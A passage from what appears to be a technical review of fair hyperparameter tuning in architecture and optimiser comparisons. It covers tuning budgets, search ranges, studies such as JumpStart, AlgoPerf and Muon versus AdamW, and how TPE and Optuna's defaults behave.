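The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks trained during the searches, and reaches the same conclusion. Saidd's 2026 comparison of nine financial forecasting models in 918 runs addresses the same weakness in the field.

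### JumpStart: 160,000 training runs

Apart from the check at 30 trials on tabular data, the studies above use one budget each, so they show little about how many trials a comparison needs. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used nearly a million GPU hours in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* and can answer this question for one field, offline policy learning. A policy is a model that chooses actions, such as how a simulated robot should move its joints. In offline learning, it trains only on recorded behaviour. The paper compares learning algorithms, and only some of them have their own architecture, but the comparisons raise the same problem with tuning.

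The study covers ten algorithms and 114 datasets. Half the datasets are continuous-control tasks, such as walking and steering through mazes, and half are Atari video games. Five algorithms ran on both halves and five on continuous control only. Omi and colleagues searched with a mixture of random search and TPE and trained 162,864 policies. Most pairs of algorithm and dataset got 200 trials, although a few algorithms averaged only about 150. To check whether the search ranges were too narrow, they looked at the best 10% of trials and found that these lay near the edges no more often than the rest, or only slightly more often.

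Scores are scaled so that a policy acting at random gets 0 and the policy that produced the recorded data gets 1, though scores can exceed 1. The study summarises them with the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of the scores, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below 1.

#### A reversal after tuning

Omi and colleagues ran the original code for several algorithms, with the settings its developers had recommended or had used on the most similar dataset, and compared the results with those of their own tuned models on 49 datasets. Two of the algorithms, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) and IQL (implicit Q-learning), estimate the future reward of actions. BCQ was ahead of IQL with the original settings, but after tuning IQL was ahead on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

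This reversal may not be due to tuning alone, because the tuned models also used different code from the originals. In a second comparison, which kept the code the same, six algorithms had a combined IQM of 0.47 on 25 datasets with a standard software library's default settings and 0.93 after full tuning. Omi and colleagues also built better defaults by taking the best 10% of trials on other datasets and using the median value of each hyperparameter. These defaults reached 0.70, about half of the gain from full tuning, without any trials on the new dataset.

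Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, learns to copy the recorded actions and often comes near the bottom of published rankings. After tuning, it ranked near the middle on continuous control and second on Atari, behind a version that copies only the better recordings.

#### How many trials before the ranking settles

Omi and colleagues treated the full search as a reference and asked how short a search could be and still produce the same ranking. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of algorithms is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed.

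| | Best score found | Ranking of the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | Most of the gain comes in the first 25–50 trials | Approaches the full-budget ranking more slowly |
| Atari | Keeps improving throughout the search | Mostly settles within 10–25 trials |

A plateau in the scores is therefore a poor sign that a comparison is finished. On continuous control, each algorithm had found good configurations before the ranking was stable, probably because many of the algorithms score so close together that small late gains can swap them. The Atari comparison has only five algorithms, and BCQ has an IQM of 0.05 while the other four are between 0.84 and 0.99. A short search is enough to put BCQ last, even though every algorithm is still improving.

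Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, but warn that rankings on continuous control can still change after that. Their curves show how quickly the rankings from short searches come to agree with those from a long one. This agreement doesn't establish that the long search found the true order, because a short search extended to the full length is bound to match it.

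#### Configurations vary more than seeds

A researcher with a fixed amount of compute can try more configurations or train the same one with more seeds. Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied across configurations and across training seeds for 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more across configurations in 92% of the pairs, and in 83% after they removed outlying configurations.

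If two algorithms each get only a handful of trials, the result of the comparison will usually depend more on which configurations the search happened to draw than on the training seeds. Omi and colleagues note that adding seeds cannot make up for a search that explored too little.

Within the best 25% of configurations for each pair, however, scores varied about as much across configurations as across seeds, so which trial scores best is partly luck, as the earlier calculations on regression to the mean would predict. Omi and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of the best 25% of trials instead of reporting the single best. They checked this by retraining configurations from near the top of each search with five seeds. The two rankings for continuous control had a τ of 0.94 by IQM and 0.83 by optimality gap, which means that roughly 97% and 92% of algorithm pairs were in the same order.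 Unlike the usual measure, averaging the top quarter favours algorithms with many good configurations over those with one excellent configuration that is hard to find.

Which hyperparameters matter also varies by algorithm. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest link with the score for every algorithm. On continuous control, the strongest link was with the discount factor (how much future rewards count) for BCQ and with network size for Decision Transformer, which predicts actions as if they were words in a text. Tuning only the learning rate, with the same number of trials for each algorithm, would have tuned some of them well and others hardly at all.

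#### The choice of datasets

Even when every model is tuned well, the best algorithm can depend on the tasks. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions with a Transformer, was the best algorithm overall on continuous control, but others led on particular groups of tasks. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets. With 12 datasets, a typical number for a published comparison, an algorithm other than ACT came first on both measures in about 24% of subsets, and with 20 datasets this fell to about 15%. The brain-signal dataset had a similar effect in the forecasting study, and no amount of tuning would remove this dependence on the choice of datasets.

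### Rankings that survived

Some rankings stayed the same after tuning. In the study by Zabërgja and colleagues, TabNet, an attention-based network for tables, ranked last both with default settings and after 100 tuning trials, by a statistically significant margin each time. Its average rank among 14 entries, which include a tuned and a default version of each method, was 13.4 by default and 11.5 after tuning. The worst of the other methods had an average rank of 9.4 with default settings, so TabNet would have ranked last even if the researchers had tuned it alone.

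Such a result doesn't require equal tuning budgets, since the winning models had the smaller budget. The RHN's loss to the LSTM is nearly as clear. On the Penn Treebank, an RHN with 24 million weights and a full hyperparameter search reached a perplexity of 62.2, while a retuned LSTM with 10 million weights reached 59.6 (lower is better).

CQL (conservative Q-learning) was among the weakest algorithms on continuous control in JumpStart. Omi and colleagues suspected a fault in their version, so they tried the original authors' code and tuning advice and got similar results. On Atari, however, CQL came third of five, so the finding that it does poorly even with tuning applies only to the continuous-control datasets.

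In these cases the gap is large compared with what tuning can add. Melis and colleagues note that when deep neural language models first replaced shallower ones, the improvements were so large that conclusions held up even with poorly controlled hyperparameters. Once researchers were comparing deep architectures with one another, the differences became small enough for tuning to determine which model ranked higher.

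A reader can judge a published lead by asking how much the baseline might gain from tuning. The best earlier LSTM was 3.6 points behind the RHN, and retuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points. In the image study, the published leads were 5 to 8 points, and tuning improved the baseline by 6 to 19 points. Leads of this size are weak evidence for an architecture unless the paper also shows a thorough hyperparameter search for the baseline.

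Harmonic Networks beat the tuned baseline by 0.8 to 3.2 points on four of the six image datasets. With equal numbers of trials and ten training runs per configuration, the difference was statistically significant on all four. The lead was much smaller than in the original paper and had disappeared on CIFAR-10, the dataset where that paper had reported it.

These studies probably overstate how often tuning overturns a ranking. Researchers tend to recheck results they already doubt, and a paper that confirms an old ranking is harder to publish than one that reverses it. Nobody has retuned a random sample of published comparisons, so the true rate is unknown.

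## Deciding what an equal tuning budget is

To give every architecture the same tuning budget, the experimenter has to pick a unit for the budget, choose a range for every hyperparameter, decide how to treat defaults that years of earlier work have refined, and decide whether the search may change a model's size. Every option helps some architectures more than others, so the experimenter should make these choices before seeing any scores and publish them with the results.

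### Trials, GPU-hours or wall-clock time

The simplest unit is the trial, but counting trials favours architectures that are slow to train, because it ignores their extra training time. If an LSTM trial takes four hours on one GPU and a Transformer trial takes one hour, running 20 trials of each takes 80 GPU-hours for the LSTM and 20 for the Transformer. A budget of 40 GPU-hours each allows 10 LSTM trials and 40 Transformer trials. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the expected best score is then 1.54 standard deviations above average for the LSTM and 2.16 for the Transformer, a gap of 0.62 that comes entirely from the change of unit.

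A budget in GPU-hours favours architectures that need less GPU time to train. That is reasonable if the reader faces the same limits on GPU time, but training speed depends on software as well as design. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports that an LSTM-based speech-recognition network in AlgoPerf, an open competition among training algorithms, trained twice as fast in PyTorch as in JAX, another software framework, because PyTorch had a specialised GPU routine for LSTMs. A budget in GPU-hours would have given that network twice as many trials in PyTorch as in JAX.

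Under a wall-clock budget, an hour on eight GPUs counts the same as an hour on one. This favours architectures whose training spreads easily over many GPUs, and search methods that can run many trials at once.

Researchers might count trials to learn how easily a design reaches a good score, or hours to choose what to train on a fixed cluster. If they log how long each trial takes, they can report both. Teja S and colleagues counted trials in their comparison of optimisers because their formula for the expected best score requires independent trials. They then repeated the analysis using time and reached the same conclusions.

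An equal tuning budget also needs a rule for failed trials. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) continued each search until it had a fixed number of feasible trials, those whose training loss stayed finite. Failed trials then don't count towards the budget, which favours methods that often diverge. If every trial counts, an unstable method gets fewer usable trials, as it would for a user.

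The searches must also have the same goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned ResNet-50 twice with the same optimiser and the same 100 configurations, allowing 186,666 training steps in one search and 233,333 in the other. The winning configurations had median errors of 22.7% and 22.6%. A team that only wants the lowest error has no reason to find the shorter schedule, so a rival tuned for speed will look faster than it is.

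### Time limits that systems overrun

Stating a budget does not ensure that every system keeps to it. AutoML systems, which automatically choose and tune models for tabular data, are often compared under a time limit. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited a comparison of their own system, Orcetra, with the established systems FLAML and AutoGluon. With a limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had won on 57.1% of 513 datasets.

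Orcetra checked the clock only before starting each new model, so a slow model could run on for minutes. Its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The machine was also overloaded, so FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer models, while Orcetra tried the same number and took longer.

Orcetra had another unfair advantage because it chose its final model by test score. Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets, stopping each search from outside the program and giving every system an equal share of the processor. Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining leads over the other two systems were not statistically significant.

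Zhang and Zhao attribute 4.8 points of the drop to choosing on the test set and most of the rest to unequal compute. An earlier run with a 30-second limit makes this split less certain, because Orcetra and FLAML had almost the same median time and Orcetra, still choosing by test score, won on 78.4% of the datasets.

Searches with the same time limit can also have different limits on the number of trials. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) compares two AutoML packages that each had two hours per data split, but one could train at most 20 models. The paper lists this cap among its limitations as a structural confound. A comparison with a time budget should report the time and number of trials that each search used.

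### Choosing the ranges

Equal numbers of trials are equal effort only if good configurations are equally easy to hit. Suppose that good values take up half the range of each hyperparameter that matters, and that a configuration is good only if all of those values are. The chance that a random trial succeeds then halves with every such hyperparameter:

| Hyperparameters that matter | Chance that one trial is good | Chance that 20 trials include a good one | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
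|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 99.7% | 11 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 72% | 47 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 27% | 191 |

Widening a range has a similar effect. If a range doubles and the good region stays the same, each trial's chance of landing in it halves. The number of hyperparameters matters here, unlike in the top-5% formula, because "good" now means reaching a particular score. A fixed number of trials therefore favours architectures with few important hyperparameters and narrow, well-placed ranges.

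Teja S and colleagues found that, with budgets of up to 16 trials, tuning only the learning rate of the Adam optimiser gave better average results on classification tasks than tuning all four of its hyperparameters. With more trials, full tuning did better on some of the tasks.

It is better to give every architecture the same tuning budget and to show the results at larger budgets as well. Giving more trials to the architecture with more hyperparameters would hide the extra tuning it needs, and anyone who later adopts that architecture will have to run those trials too.

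Identical ranges for every architecture are usually unfair because, like a shared learning rate, a shared range favours whichever method it suits. Choi and colleagues explain that hyperparameters with the same name can behave differently in different optimisers. For example, Nesterov momentum tolerates larger momentum values than ordinary momentum, and in less closely related optimisers the same name can refer to quantities in different units.

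Setting separate search ranges for each architecture can introduce a different bias, because the ranges depend on what the experimenter already knows. Choi and colleagues based their first guesses on experience with particular models and optimisers, then set their ranges after an initial round of wide searches. They admit that the effort behind those ranges is hard to quantify. Ranges chosen this way favour the architecture the experimenter knows best, which is often the new one.

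A mechanical rule reduces this bias. Teja S and colleagues ran a wide random search for each optimiser, kept every configuration that scored within 20% of the best, and fitted distributions to the remaining values. They used these distributions for all tasks. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) takes ranges from the best settings on many earlier tasks. Ranges that covered every best setting were nearly as wide as the original ones, while ranges based on percentiles cut the volume of the search space by more than 90%.

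An experimenter comparing architectures can run the same number of pilot trials for each one, set the hyperparameter ranges by the same rule, and count those trials in the budget.

### Winners at the edge of a range

If the best learning rate in a search is the largest one allowed, an even larger one might have been better. Choi and colleagues checked that the best values lay away from the edges of the search ranges for every optimiser in every experiment. If an initial range was a poor choice, they searched again, and they published both the initial and final ranges.

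Their results show how far a good value can lie from the usual one. Adam and its relatives use a small constant, ε, to prevent division by zero, usually set to 10⁻⁸ in Adam. The best ResNet-50 in the study used NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε set to 9,475. Across four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude.

A single best value near the edge of its search range is weak evidence that the range is too narrow. If a hyperparameter has no effect on the score, its best value will fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the range 10% of the time, measured on a log scale for hyperparameters such as the learning rate. With six such hyperparameters, at least one best value will fall there 47% of the time. It is better to compare the best tenth of the trials with the rest, as Omi and colleagues did in JumpStart. If the best trials cluster near an edge and the others do not, the range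 is probably too narrow.

The experimenter should then widen the range and run more trials for that architecture, and give every other architecture the same number of extra trials. Extending only the search that hit an edge would make the tuning unequal. Some edges are natural limits, such as a dropout rate of zero, and need no extension. A best value in the middle of its range is a good sign but doesn't rule out a better region outside.

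A hyperparameter search range that is too narrow puts an architecture at a disadvantage if its good values lie outside that range. This tends to hurt older baselines when the experimenter copies the ranges from the new architecture.

### Defaults that carry years of earlier tuning

An established architecture comes with defaults that many teams have improved over the years, through trials nobody can count. Past tuning can also influence the design of the architecture itself. Dahl and colleagues note that Adam would unsurprisingly work especially well on architectures whose designers trained them with Adam all along. They do not object to such uncounted tuning as long as the resulting settings also work on new tasks.

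There is a limit to how well any one setting can work across tasks. Dahl and colleagues sampled 100 settings for each of four optimisers and tried them on eight tasks. For every optimiser, each setting was at least 16.9% worse than the best available setting on at least one task.

Some optimisers also have better default settings than others. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) compared fifteen optimisers on eight problems, in 53,760 training runs. The smallest budget was one run with the default settings, and the others were 25, 50 and 75 random trials. SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser) and momentum had poor defaults, which any well-tuned competitor could beat. Running several optimisers with default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as spending the same compute on tuning one of them.

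Including each architecture's default configuration as a trial favours the architecture with the longer history, but it is the right choice when the question is what a user would get today. Leaving the defaults out helps newer architectures, although search ranges centred on well-known values bring back much of the old knowledge. To compare the designs themselves, the experimenter can build new defaults for all the architectures by the same procedure, on datasets outside the comparison, as Omi and colleagues did.

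### Searching or matching model size

Larger networks often score higher, so a comparison needs to control for size. Matching the number of weights favours architectures that do more computation with each weight. A convolutional network reuses its weights at every position in an image, so it can have far fewer weights than a fully connected network and still take longer to run.

If the search chooses the network size and the budget counts trials, a large network uses no more of the budget than a small one. The search will then tend towards the largest size in the range, which favours architectures that gain most from being large. If the budget counts GPU-hours, each large trial takes time that could have gone to several small ones, which favours architectures that already do well when small.

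A reasonable compromise is to set the same cap for every architecture on whatever will be scarce in use, such as memory or time per prediction, and let each search choose depth and width below it. An equal cap is not enough if only one architecture's search has that freedom. Melis and colleagues, for example, searched several depths for the LSTM but only one for each of the other architectures.

### How optimiser research met the same problem

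Researchers who compare optimisers faced the same choices, and their results contradicted each other for years.

In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar methods, which adjust the step size for each weight, gave worse results than plain SGD. They had tuned the learning rate and its schedule but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. Choi and colleagues used the original code to repeat one of these experiments, which trained the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and also found Adam to be worse. When they tuned momentum and ε as well, all four optimisers in the experiment reached almost the same test error. They also reversed rankings from a 2019 benchmark by tuning more than the learning rate, and concluded that the search space may be the most important reason for published rankings of optimisers.

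Their explanation is that some optimisers can imitate others. The momentum method is SGD when its momentum is set to zero, and Adam behaves almost like the momentum method when ε is very large. An optimiser that can imitate another should never do worse than it, provided the search finds the settings needed to do so. In their experiments, the more general optimiser never did worse, within the margin of error.

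If a new network has a setting that turns it into the baseline, such as one that switches off its new layer, but it still scores clearly below the baseline after tuning, the search was too short or its ranges were wrong.

Teja S and colleagues estimated each optimiser's expected best score and plotted it against the tuning budget. Tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable choice at every budget they tried. Variants of SGD were about 20% behind at small budgets and about 10% behind at large ones. As the budget grew, Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned steadily narrowed the gap to 2–3%.

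The two studies seem to disagree about whether to tune everything. Choi and colleagues say that anyone who can do tens of runs should tune all the hyperparameters, whereas Teja S and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate was safer. The difference probably comes from the search ranges. Choi and colleagues adjusted theirs to each task, while Teja S and colleagues used one set for all tasks, so their searches covered more poor settings. What to tune depends on how much the experimenter already knows about the ranges.

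Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, used the VGG-16 experiment to show that a researcher can choose a grid on which SGD clearly beats Adam or one on which they tie. The confidence intervals would have looked convincing in both cases, because a significance test measures the noise within a search and cannot account for the choice of ranges.

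Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that may choose any hyperparameter ranges and seeds within a time limit, and may discard any results it dislikes. A procedure is safe if the demon cannot use it to support both a claim and its opposite. They defend against the demon by splitting a long random search into groups and accepting a conclusion only if all the groups agree. They prove that this works if the allowed ranges do not differ too much.

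In practice they used a looser version. They first moved the range for ε until Adam's results began to get worse, then ran 200 random trials per optimiser. They drew small samples from these trials 10,000 times and recorded which conclusion each sample supported. About 79% of the samples supported the conclusion that SGD was no better than Adam. This counts as a finding if the threshold is 75% agreement, but at 80% the procedure gives no conclusion. The defence protects against contradictory conclusions, but it often leaves close comparisons undecided.

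### AlgoPerf's rules and results

AlgoPerf turned these lessons into rules. Its organisers measure how quickly a training algorithm brings a network to a fixed validation score, on fixed hardware. Entrants choose one of two rulesets:

- Under external tuning, an entrant supplies one search space, or a list of configurations, for all tasks. The organisers run five trials and count the time of the fastest. They repeat this five times with new seeds and take the median.
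- Under self-tuning, an algorithm may have no hyperparameters left for the user to set. Any tuning it does takes place on the clock, and the time limit is three times as long.

The organisers cut the planned number of external tuning trials from 20 to five, mainly to save compute. Such a small budget favours algorithms that work well across a broad range of hyperparameter values, and entrants who already know a few good settings. The winner, an implementation of the optimiser Distributed Shampoo, was submitted with a list of exactly five configurations.

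Kasimbeg and colleagues report the results for 18 submissions. Distributed Shampoo trained about 28% faster than the externally tuned baseline, averaged over eight tasks. Schedule Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest and was the only entry to beat the self-tuning baseline, by about 8%. It would have ranked eighth under the external tuning rules. However, on the seven tasks that both could train, Schedule Free AdamW was about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline, although the baseline had five trials and Schedule Free AdamW had one.

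The repeated searches were necessary on one task, ResNet-50, where three entries, including the baseline and Distributed Shampoo, reached the target in at least one of the five searches but not in most of them. With a single search, any of the three could have counted as a success. The whole evaluation took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, and the organisers suggest three repeats instead of five in future. They also ask inventors of training algorithms to publish a tuning procedure that depends on the user's budget.

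### Muon and AdamW: the winner depends on the unit

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared the optimisers AdamW and Muon with equal numbers of trials, measuring the results by both data and time. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and reshapes each update to be about equally strong in every direction, which takes extra matrix multiplications.

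The tests used two small language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million weights, and an image network with 2.7 million weights. The image network trained twice on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, once with the same number of images per class and once with a long-tailed set whose largest class had about 100 times as many images as the smallest.

Each optimiser had 23 candidate configurations and one training seed per task. Twelve candidates came from an initial grid, six from an extension of the ranges, and five from a final audit with more extreme values. The chosen learning rates for AdamW and Muon were inside the tested range on every task. For a third optimiser, a variant of Muon, the chosen configuration had the lowest learning rate and the highest weight decay on offer in all four tasks, so Akhtar and colleagues advise caution with that optimiser's results.

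They then froze the chosen configurations, trained each with five new seeds, and opened the test sets once. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. To compare whole training runs, they averaged the validation loss along each run, first against the data processed and then against training time:

| Task | Muon's gain at equal data | Muon's gain at equal time | Muon's training speed, as a share of AdamW's |
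|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | 3.25% | −6.96% | 38% |
| Larger language model | 4.46% | −3.38% | 47% |
| Images, balanced | 16.98% | 19.68% | 34% |
| Images, long-tailed | 22.44% | 22.31% | 41% |

On the image tasks, Muon led AdamW at both equal data and equal training time. On the language models, Muon led at equal data, but AdamW led at equal time. The optimiser step took 56–70% of Muon's training time and 6–9% of AdamW's, and Muon's gain on language was too small to make up for the difference. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic version of Muon on one GPU and do not extend the result to large models, where other researchers have reported a much smaller slowdown.

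They also measured how much each optimiser loses from a short search. They put the 23 candidates in random order 10,000 times and looked at the best configuration among the first few. The regret is the gap between its loss and the loss of the best of all 23, as a percentage:

| Candidates tried | AdamW's regret | Muon's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

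Muon needs more candidates than AdamW to get close to its own best, so the number of candidates could change which one ranks first. If these average regrets applied to the smaller language model, then at equal data AdamW would lead by roughly 2% with one candidate each, and Muon would lead by roughly 2% with five. This is only an illustration, because the regrets are averages over four tasks and come from shorter training runs.

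Akhtar and colleagues point out that equal numbers of candidates did not mean equal tuning time either. At the speeds in the first table, Muon's 23 candidates took two to three times as long as AdamW's. In the same number of hours as AdamW, Muon could have tried only 8 to 11 candidates. The regret at ten candidates suggests that this would have made its result less than 1% worse, a loss well below its gains at equal data.

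The regrets depend on the search ranges, so a different set of candidates could change which optimiser looks harder to tune. The configurations for both optimisers were chosen by loss at equal data, with a single seed, and then reused for the comparison at equal time. Selecting by loss at equal time might have led to different configurations.

### Curves instead of a single budget

The Muon study would have misled readers if it had reported only one budget unit or one number of candidates. A researcher can avoid this by plotting the expected best score against the tuning budget for every architecture on the same axes, once with the budget in trials and once in GPU-hours. For random search, the trials already run are enough to estimate these curves, but a Bayesian search has to be repeated in full several times.

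If one architecture is ahead at every budget and in both units, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of budget. If the curves cross, it does. In the invented example, the LSTM is better with up to eight trials and the Transformer with nine or more. Real crossing points are much less certain, as the news-classification results showed, so the researcher should give a range for the crossing and call the architectures tied inside it.

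For readers who need a single verdict, the researcher should choose a budget before the search starts, match it to the budget the intended users have, and state it in the same sentence as the result. Choosing the budget after seeing the curves would let the researcher pick the winner. Averaging the scores over all budgets is no better, because it hides where the curves cross and gives weight to budgets that no user has.

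If the curves cross near the end of the search, or the gap between them is still shrinking there, the ranking at larger budgets is unknown. The researcher can extend the search by the same amount for every architecture, or limit the claim to the budgets tested. If the curves cross in one unit but not the other, the researcher should report results in both units and name the hardware and software, because a faster implementation could move a crossing measured in hours without moving one measured in trials.

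## Running a Bayesian hyperparameter search

Once the experimenter has settled the budget and the ranges, an algorithm has to choose which configurations to try. Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to pick the next configuration, in a loop:

1. Train and score a few random configurations.
2. Fit a model that predicts the score from the configuration. A prediction from this surrogate model takes seconds, while a real trial can take hours.
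3. Apply an acquisition function, a rule that rates how promising an untried configuration is, and pick the one it rates highest.
4. Train and score that configuration, add the result to the data, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The acquisition function has to balance exploitation (trying configurations close to the best ones so far) against exploration (trying regions with few trials). Pure exploitation would keep refining the first decent configuration, and pure exploration would hardly differ from random search.

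### Gaussian processes and expected improvement

The classic surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For each configuration λ, it predicts a normal distribution over scores. The mean μ is close to the scores of nearby trials, and the standard deviation σ grows with distance from those trials.

Suppose the score is an error, so lower is better, and let y* be the lowest error so far. A trial with error y improves on it by y* − y if y is below y*, and by nothing otherwise. The expected improvement is the average of this quantity over the predicted distribution:

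EI(λ) = ∫ (y* − y) p(y | λ) dy, taken over all y below y*

For a normal distribution the integral has an exact solution:

EI(λ) = (y* − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (y* − μ) / σ

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is its density at z.

Suppose the best error so far is 14.2%. The model predicts 14.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for a configuration close to the best one, and 15.0% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points for one in an untested region. The expected improvements are 0.22 and 0.46 points, so the search tries the second. It will probably be worse than the current best, but it could be much better. A rule that maximised the probability of improvement would choose the first, which has an 84% chance of beating 14.2%, against 34% for the second.

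### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models where the good configurations lie and where the poor ones lie, rather than predicting scores from configurations. A Parzen estimator is a smooth density made by placing a small bell curve on each observed point and averaging the curves. "Tree-structured" refers to search spaces in which some hyperparameters exist only for certain values of others. For example, a third layer's dropout rate exists only if the network has at least three layers.

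Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, sets out the algorithm, which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011. After the random trials, each step works as follows:

1. Sort the finished trials by score. Put the best share q of them into a good group and the rest into a poor group.
2. Fit a density l(λ) to the good group and a density g(λ) to the poor group. Each also includes one very broad curve, the prior, which covers the whole range and normally has the same weight as a single trial.
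3. Draw a set of candidates at random from l.
4. Train the candidate with the highest ratio l(λ)/g(λ).

The ratio is high where good trials are common and poor ones are rare. It also ranks candidates in the same order as expected improvement. To see why, let y* now be the score that separates the two groups, with a share q of all scores below it. TPE assumes that configurations with scores below y* follow the density l and all others follow g, regardless of how far their scores are from y*. The overall density of configurations is then p(λ) = q l(λ) + (1 − q) g(λ).

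Bayes' rule gives p(y | λ) = p(λ | y) p(y) / p(λ), and p(λ | y) equals l(λ) for every y below y*. Inserting this into the integral for expected improvement gives

EI(λ) = l(λ) / [q l(λ) + (1 − q) g(λ)] × ∫ (y* − y) p(y) dy

The integral no longer contains λ, so it is the same for every candidate. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by l(λ) leaves

EI(λ) ∝ 1 / [q + (1 − q) g(λ)/l(λ)]

which rises whenever l/g rises. TPE can therefore rank its candidates without ever computing a predicted score.

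Because of this simplifying assumption, the probability of improvement is q times the same fraction, so under TPE it always agrees with expected improvement. The two criteria disagreed in the Gaussian-process example because one configuration offered a small chance of a large gain. TPE cannot represent that difference, and Watanabe describes it as tending to search locally.

### One step with ten learning rates

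Suppose a search has a single hyperparameter, the learning rate, with a range from 0.00001 to 0.1 on a log scale. Ten random trials have finished, with these invented results:

| Learning rate | Validation error (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.000016 | 31.0 |
| 0.000032 | 27.5 |
| 0.000079 | 22.0 |
| 0.00013 | 20.4 |
| 0.00040 | 16.1 |
| 0.00079 | 14.8 |
| 0.0025 | 14.2 |
| 0.013 | 17.9 |
| 0.032 | 35.0 |
| 0.063 | 88.0 |

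With a good group of 10%, only the trial at 0.0025 is in it. Half of the weight in l therefore belongs to a bell curve centred on 0.0025 and the other half to the prior. The density g consists of nine bell curves and the prior, with a tenth of the weight each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the prior is flat and that every bell curve has a standard deviation of half a power of ten. The algorithm draws its candidates from l, and five of them might be these:

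| Candidate | l | g | l/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00050 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 0.0013 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 2.6 |
| 0.0032 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| 0.0063 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.040 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.5 |

The eleventh trial will use a learning rate of 0.0032. This is slightly above the best rate so far because the nearest poor trial below that rate is closer to it than the nearest one above. With q = 0.1, the candidate has an estimated 29% chance of scoring in the best tenth, compared with 10% for a random trial.

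The trial at 0.00079 was almost as good as the best one, but TPE puts it in the poor group and gives it the same weight as the run with an error of 88%. Suppose the true errors of the two best rates are 14.2% and 14.8% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in the earlier example of architectures A and B. The two rates would then swap places in about a quarter of repeated searches, and in those searches TPE would start around 0.0008 instead.

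### What the default settings do to a short search

Optuna, a widely used open-source tuning library, has TPE as its default method. Its source code sets these values unless the user changes them:

- The first ten trials are random.
- Each later step draws 24 candidates from l.
- The good group contains 10% of the finished trials, rounded up, with a maximum of 25.

A search of ten trials or fewer at these settings is random search. The five-trial searches in Saidd's forecasting study are short enough for this to apply. Running a random search of ten trials is fine, but a reader who sees it described as "Bayesian optimisation with TPE" will assume that the search used earlier scores to choose later configurations.

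In a 20-trial search, the first ten trials are random and TPE guides the other ten. It bases its model of good configurations on only the best completed trial when choosing trial 11, and on the best two when choosing trials 12 to 20. The quality of those configurations is mostly luck, since ten random trials have only a 40% chance of including one from the top 5% of the search space. In the other 60% of searches, TPE starts by searching near a configuration outside the top 5%.

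The size of the good group also depends on the library. Optuna's code includes the default settings of Hyperopt, an older TPE library, which runs 20 random trials first and lets the good group grow with the square root of the number of trials:

| Finished trials | Good group in Optuna | Good group with Hyperopt's settings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | none yet (random phase) |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 | 2 |
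| 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 250 | 25 | 4 |

The same 20-trial search would be entirely random with Hyperopt's default settings. Defaults also change between versions of the same library. Optuna released version 5 in September 2026 with what its release notes describe as the first major update to the default method since version 1.5. Earlier versions fitted a separate density to each hyperparameter by default, so they could not represent a learning rate that works well only with a large batch size. The review *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) gives this as one reason Gaussian processes do better when hyperparameters interact strongly. Version 5 fits one joint density over all hyperparameters for single-objective searches.

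According to Optuna's release notes, version 5 also calculates the widths of the bell curves differently. The widths matter most when there are few good trials. Under the version 4 rule that Watanabe describes, the curve around a single good trial had to be at least half as wide as the range. In the learning-rate example, that is two powers of ten instead of half a power of ten, so the eleventh trial would have been little better than a random one. A paper that reports "TPE, 20 trials" without the library and its version leaves out part of the tuning procedure.

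Running trials in parallel lengthens the random phase, because Optuna counts only finished trials toward it. With eight machines, about 17 trials have started by the time the tenth finishes, so a 20-trial search would have only about three guided trials. By default, Optuna 5 treats trials that are still running as poor ones, which prevents the machines from trying nearly the same configuration.

An experimenter can run fewer random trials, but then the first good point comes from an even smaller sample. Watanabe advises starting the search from configurations that already have a strong record. That is good advice for tuning a single model, but in an architecture comparison it favours the established architecture, just as including default configurations does, unless every architecture gets its starting points from the same procedure.

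### Pruning and short trials

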